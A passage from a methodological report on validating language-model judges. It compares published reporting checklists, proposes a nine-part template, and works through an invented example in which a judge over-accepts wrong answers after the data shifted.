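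*Reliability without Validity* reports that people usually validate judges by how often they match the human label exactly, without correcting for chance. Fiedler says it is common practice to give raw scores with no correction or interval. The available counts come from neighbouring fields. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks, of which 64.0% relied on a single run without controlling for randomness. They also cite a review of 72 security and software-engineering papers, which found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper; the papers discussed only 15.7% of those pitfalls. Neither figure is about judges in particular, and neither survey, as cited, counts how often papers measure a judge's errors on the data it actually grades.

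### What published guidance asks for

The table compares four sets of guidance. Fiedler's is a seven-point checklist for correcting judge scores, and Ayyagari's is an eight-point protocol for leaderboards. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance for business researchers who use language models to label text. Baltes and colleagues wrote guidelines for software-engineering studies, with requirements ("must") and recommendations ("should").

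| What to report | Fiedler | Ayyagari | Camuffo and colleagues | Baltes and colleagues | Helps with shifted data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Estimand, and whether the score is corrected | If there is only one judge, limit the claim to it | Definition of the quality measured, with examples for each grade | Must define the quality measured | Only if it names the new data |
| Human labels | Size and design of the calibration set | – | Fixed audit set; expert labels for 5–10% of items if verdicts feed a regression | Should check a sample against experts | Yes, if they come from the test data |
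| Judge's errors | Sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals | – | Agreement, with intervals | Should report agreement | Yes, if measured on the test data |
| Errors on different models | Difference in J, with an interval | – | – | – | Yes |
| Re-runs | Whether the interval includes them | At least five, with flip rates and waver fractions | At least 10 for each of three prompts, for single labels | Should repeat, and justify the number | Only for stability |
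| Other judges | – | A second model family | A second family where stakes allow | Should compare with an open model | A little, but judges can share errors |
| Correction | Name of the method | – | Results with and without it, if verdicts feed a regression | – | Depends on the method |
| Rankings | Interval for each difference | Neighbouring ranks the data can't separate | – | Should use suitable statistical tests | No |
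| Changes in the judge | – | Version and settings | Audit set regraded after each change | Must give the version and say whether the study tested results over time | Shows a changed judge, but not changed answers |
| Limits | Weaker claim if J is low or differs between models | Ties reported as ties | Uses for which model labels are unsuitable | Must discuss how far results generalise | Yes |

Only Fiedler's checklist covers whether the judge makes the same errors on different models' answers, and none of the four includes a transport test. Ayyagari's protocol is meant to measure a judge's consistency, so an evaluator could follow all of it without collecting a human label. The audit set that Camuffo and colleagues recommend is a set of anchors, so it would not detect a case where the judge behaves as before but the wrong answers it grades are more persuasive.

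Rao and Callison-Burch have an eleven-item checklist, mostly about agreement figures. It includes the share of items on which the judge abstains, because a change in that share is often the first visible sign of an unstable prompt or of shifted data. The share is easy to compute and needs no labels. If it rises from 2% on the old answers to 9% on the new ones, the judge is clearly having trouble with something. A steady share is less informative, since the judge may give confident verdicts on persuasive wrong answers.

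The checklist also warns against listing several correlation coefficients for right-or-wrong verdicts, because Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's are equal for such verdicts. In the running example, all three are 0.61. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest also giving Cohen's kappa, since the gap between it and the correlation reflects how far the judge's acceptance rate is from the humans'. But the judge in the example accepts 60% of the calibration answers and the humans accept 50%, and its kappa is 0.60, only 0.01 below the correlation. Few readers would notice that gap, so printing the two acceptance rates is clearer.

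### Which rules are binding

None of this guidance creates a legal duty specific to language-model judges. The "must" items of Baltes and colleagues are binding only where a journal or reviewer enforces them, and they advise reviewers to treat most missing information as a reason to ask for revisions.

Government guidance is also mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide, AI 800-2, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened for comment in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guide asks evaluators to:

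- check judges against human judgements on a representative sample
- report uncertainty
- keep the judge's logs along with those of the graded model.

It lists prediction-powered inference and the use of several judges as options. When the data have shifted, a representative sample has to come from the new data.

According to the network's guide, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results are valid both within the test and outside it. This requirement applies only to developers who choose to sign the Code. A judge with unmeasured errors could undermine reproducibility and both kinds of validity.

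*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a stricter standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report must meet all 28 criteria to count as giving outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

### A template

The template below follows the order in which an evaluator works. "High stakes" means the result will decide a release, show whether a model is under a safety limit, or support a public ranking. The last column shows which parts the published checklists already cover. Items marked "no" come from combining the results of earlier sections.

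| Part | Always report | Add when stakes are high | In published checklists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The quantity, the questions and models it covers, and the decision it supports | A plan written beforehand, with the largest error that wouldn't change the decision | Yes, except that error margin |
| 2. Differences in the data | What changed since the judge was checked, with counts | Results for two or three groups chosen in advance | No |
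| 3. Human labels | Number, sampling method, who labelled and what they could see | Two labellers per item, and a third to settle disagreements | Partly |
| 4. Judge error rates | Confusion matrix, sensitivity, specificity and J on the test data, with intervals; missing verdicts | The same for every graded model | Yes |
| 5. Re-runs | Flip rate from a second run on the test data | Five or more runs, and a judge from another model family | Yes |
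| 6. Corrected estimate | Raw score, corrected score, method, and an interval with its sources of error | The estimate from human labels alone | Mostly |
| 7. Transport test | If old labels affect the estimate, their mean error on new labels | An equivalence test with the margin from part 1 | No |
| 8. Repeatability | Judge version, prompt, settings, dates, raw output and retries | Anchor items regraded before and after the job | Yes |
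| 9. Limits | What the result doesn't cover | The smallest change in the judge's error rates that would reverse the conclusion | Partly |

Part 1 should specify whether the claim is about only these questions or all questions like them. NIST makes this distinction in another 2026 publication, AI 800-3. In the running example, suppose humans label a random 200 of the 1,000 answers and find half of those 200 correct. The interval is 0.50 ± 0.06 for the 1,000 answers and 0.50 ± 0.07 for all similar questions. The difference is small here, but it would be large if humans had labelled 900 of the 1,000.

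Any statement about the new model's accuracy needs some labels from the new data, even when little depends on it, because nothing else in the template can show that the judge has started accepting more wrong answers. When stakes are low, the evaluator can collect fewer labels and report a wider interval. Camuffo and colleagues sensibly recommend matching the rigour of a study to its stakes, but they ask descriptive studies only to reduce and report the variation in a model's labels, which is too little for a judge on shifted data. They reserve validation samples for studies that test hypotheses.

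### The template filled in

The numbers in this example are invented. A company will release a new model if it answers at least 60% of customer questions correctly. The judge marks 700 of the new model's 1,000 answers correct. As in the earlier example of a failed calibration, the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, but the evaluator doesn't know this at the start.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
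| 1. Claim | Share of the new model's answers to customer questions that qualified reviewers would call correct. Release requires 60%. Largest acceptable error from an old calibration: 5 points. |
| 2. Differences in the data | Same rubric and source of questions. New developer. Median answer length 310 words, up from 140. All answers in English. |
| 3. Human labels | 200 of the 1,000 answers, drawn at random. Two reviewers per answer, who saw neither the verdict nor the model's name. A third settled 22 disagreements. |
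| 4. Judge error rates | Accepted 90 of 100 correct answers and 50 of 100 incorrect ones. Sensitivity 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94), specificity 0.50 (0.40 to 0.60), J 0.40 (0.29 to 0.51). Change in specificity since the old check: −0.20 (−0.33 to −0.07). |
| 5. Re-runs | A second run changed 50 of 1,000 verdicts, a flip rate of 5%. Raw scores 0.700 and 0.698. |
| 6. Corrected estimate | Raw score 0.70. PPI++ with the new labels: 0.50 (0.44 to 0.56). New labels alone: 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57). Both intervals cover sampling error only. |
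| 7. Transport test | The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old labels gives 0.67. On the new labels it is 17 points too high (90% interval 8 to 25). Failed, so not used. |
| 8. Repeatability | Dated model version, temperature zero, all output saved. Six calls gave no verdict, and all six succeeded on the one permitted retry. Regrading the 200 old answers changed 9 verdicts. |
| 9. Limits | No evidence about other languages. Too few labels to measure specificity separately for short and long answers. No comparison with the old model. |

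Parts 4 and 8 together help explain what went wrong. The judge changed 9 verdicts on old answers, about as many as a 5% flip rate would produce by chance, so it is probably the same as before. But its specificity is much lower on the new answers, which means the answers changed. Part 2 offers a possible reason, since mistakes might be harder to spot in long answers, but the evaluator would need more labels to test that.

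The judge was off by 20 points in both runs, so the stable second run in part 5 would have falsely reassured someone who checked only for stability. The judge's verdicts also add little once the new labels exist, narrowing the interval about as much as 36 extra labels would.

### What the evaluator can say

An evaluator could write any of these sentences about the invented data without misstating a single number:

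| Sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Our validated judge found that the new model answers 70% of questions correctly." | Overclaim. The validation was on another model's answers, and 70% is the judge's acceptance rate. |
| "After correction for judge error, the new model is right 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 76%)." | Overclaim. The interval assumes the old specificity, which the new labels contradict. |
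| "The new model is right about 50% of the time on questions like these (95% interval 44% to 56%), so it doesn't meet the 60% standard. The judge's raw score was 70% because it accepts half of this model's wrong answers." | Supported by the evidence. |

The second sentence is more likely to mislead a careful reader because it includes a named correction and a credible-looking interval but omits that the labels came from a different model.

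Without new labels, the evaluator could only make a conditional statement, which isn't enough to justify a release: "The judge marked 70% of the answers correct. If its error rates are the same as on the old model, the true figure is about 67%, but if its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60, the figure is 60%."

### Whether to report a score, a comparison or neither

The evaluator can choose the form of the result from the evidence available:

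| Evidence | What to report |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the test data, and an interval entirely on one side of the decision threshold | The model's accuracy, with the interval |
| Random labels, but an interval that includes the threshold | The interval, and that the question is undecided |
| Labels for two models that settle which is better, but leave each one's accuracy too uncertain | Only the comparison, with its own interval |
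| Labels from old data only | Conditional figures, as in the statement above |
| An interval for J on the test data that includes zero | No judge-based score; human labels alone |
| Labellers who can't agree on what counts as correct | No score until the definition is clearer |

An equivalence test could justify reporting a score based on old labels, but it is rarely worthwhile for a single new model. With a margin of 5 points, the Rogan-Gladen correction in the running example would need about 1,400 new labels for an 80% chance of passing, even if the judge hadn't changed. Those labels would be enough on their own to estimate the model's accuracy to within 3 points.

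The row about comparisons needs a way to tell when a gap between raw scores is large enough to trust. For models A and B, the arithmetic of the judged rate gives

raw gap = J × true gap + θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity),

where every gap and difference is A minus B, J is the judge's value on A's answers, and θ is B's true accuracy. If neither error rate differs by more than 10 points between the models, the last two terms together can't exceed 10 points in either direction. A raw gap of more than 10 points, plus an allowance for sampling error, must then point the right way, provided J is above zero.

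In Fiedler's biology comparison, Mistral Large's sensitivity as a judge differed by 24 points between the two models it graded, so the raw gap of 13 points couldn't show which was better. The evaluator needs labels for both models to set a limit on such differences, and should say so if the limit is only a guess.

Correcting both models' scores with labels for only one model's outputs is a poor substitute for labeling outputs from both. Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose J was 0.3 on one of them. When its J was 0.6 on the other, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction had a larger error than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

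For rankings, Ayyagari recommends treating two neighbouring models as tied unless resampling the same questions for both shows a clear difference between them. Checking whether each model clearly beats a shared baseline isn't enough. Models that win 80% and 78% of comparisons with the baseline may both clearly beat it and still be indistinguishable from each other.

Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model labels to decide individual cases with serious consequences, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis. They also rule out using these labels for qualities whose definition experts disagree on.

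### Cost

Human labels account for most of the cost. Jain and colleagues' labellers took about six and a half minutes per item to grade feedback on student programs. At that pace, one person needs about 22 hours to label 200 items, and two people who each label all 200 need 44 hours between them. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues found, running the judge a second time over 1,000 answers and on two rounds of 200 anchors would cost at most about $10.

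The International Network's guide doesn't rank the steps for an evaluator with little money. For shifted data, the best first step is to label a random sample of the test set, since those labels can support a score even if the judge turns out to be useless. Saving the raw output costs almost nothing and can't be done later. A second run comes next, but more runs and more judges can wait because they can't show whether a verdict is right.

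By this standard, someone who wants one average score would gain far more by spending money on human labels than on the repeated verdicts included in some published budgets. For single labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five wordings of the prompt, with 20 runs of each on each of two models. That makes 120 to 200 verdicts per item, or up to 200,000 for 1,000 answers, costing about $40 to $1,500. The repetition helps the researchers they advise, who often need a dependable label for every item.

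Ayyagari calls the cost of five runs negligible compared with the cost of training a model, but admits it is a burden for people who test many prompts or small changes. They can use single runs while experimenting and the full template for the result they publish.

The number of labels needed depends on the decision. With 50 labels, the invented company would get 50% ± 14 points, which doesn't rule out the required 60%. With 200, the margin would shrink to 7 points, which is enough to rule it out. If the labels had shown 85% correct, 50 would have been more than enough.

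### Ticking boxes

A report can satisfy a checklist and still be wrong. In the invented example, the evaluator could run the judge five times, add a judge from another family, publish the flip rates and archive everything. If the second judge overrated the same persuasive answers, the report would follow Ayyagari's protocol but score the model 20 points too high. Similarly, the criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover whether a report gives enough information for others to scrutinise and repeat a test, but a fully described test can give the wrong answer.

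Good diagnostic values can also be misleading, as they were in Fiedler's mathematics comparison. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J between models as warning signs and sets no pass mark for either.

One remedy is to write next to each part what result would have changed the conclusion. For part 7, the invented company would write that an error of more than 5 points rules out the old calibration. Someone who can't name such a result probably doesn't know why the part is there. Publishing counts also helps, because readers can then recalculate the error rates and notice, for instance, that a specificity was estimated from only 12 wrong answers.

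### Arbitrary thresholds

Baltes and colleagues repeat a standard rule for Krippendorff's alpha: discard data below 0.667, draw only tentative conclusions from data up to 0.8, and treat data above that as reliable. The judge in the running example has an alpha of about 0.60 against the human labels on its calibration set. Anyone following the rule would discard its verdicts, even though the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true score from them when the judge's error rates are stable.

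Camuffo and colleagues recommend human review or a redesign when kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4. In their own data, two Gemini models gave the same label 75% of the time and had a kappa of exactly zero. Kappa can be that low when one model gives nearly every item the same label, so a low value is a reason to check how often each model gave each label before a redesign.

The advice to have experts label 5% to 10% of the items has a different weakness, because precision depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the percentage. Labeling 5% of 1,000 answers gives 50 labels, which is often too few, while 5% of 100,000 gives 5,000, which is usually far more than needed.

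The International Network's guide suggests a rule of thumb for tuning the tested model: use 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. It adds that absolute numbers matter more. For a judge with 200 labelled answers, this split would leave only 40 to 60 for measuring errors. With 50, the interval for J would be about ±0.21.

Ayyagari's minimum of five runs is also a compromise. Five runs on each of hundreds of answers are more than enough to measure the average flip rate, but far too few to establish the verdict on any one answer. If a judge rejects an answer all five times, the chance that it would accept the answer on the next call could still be over 40%.
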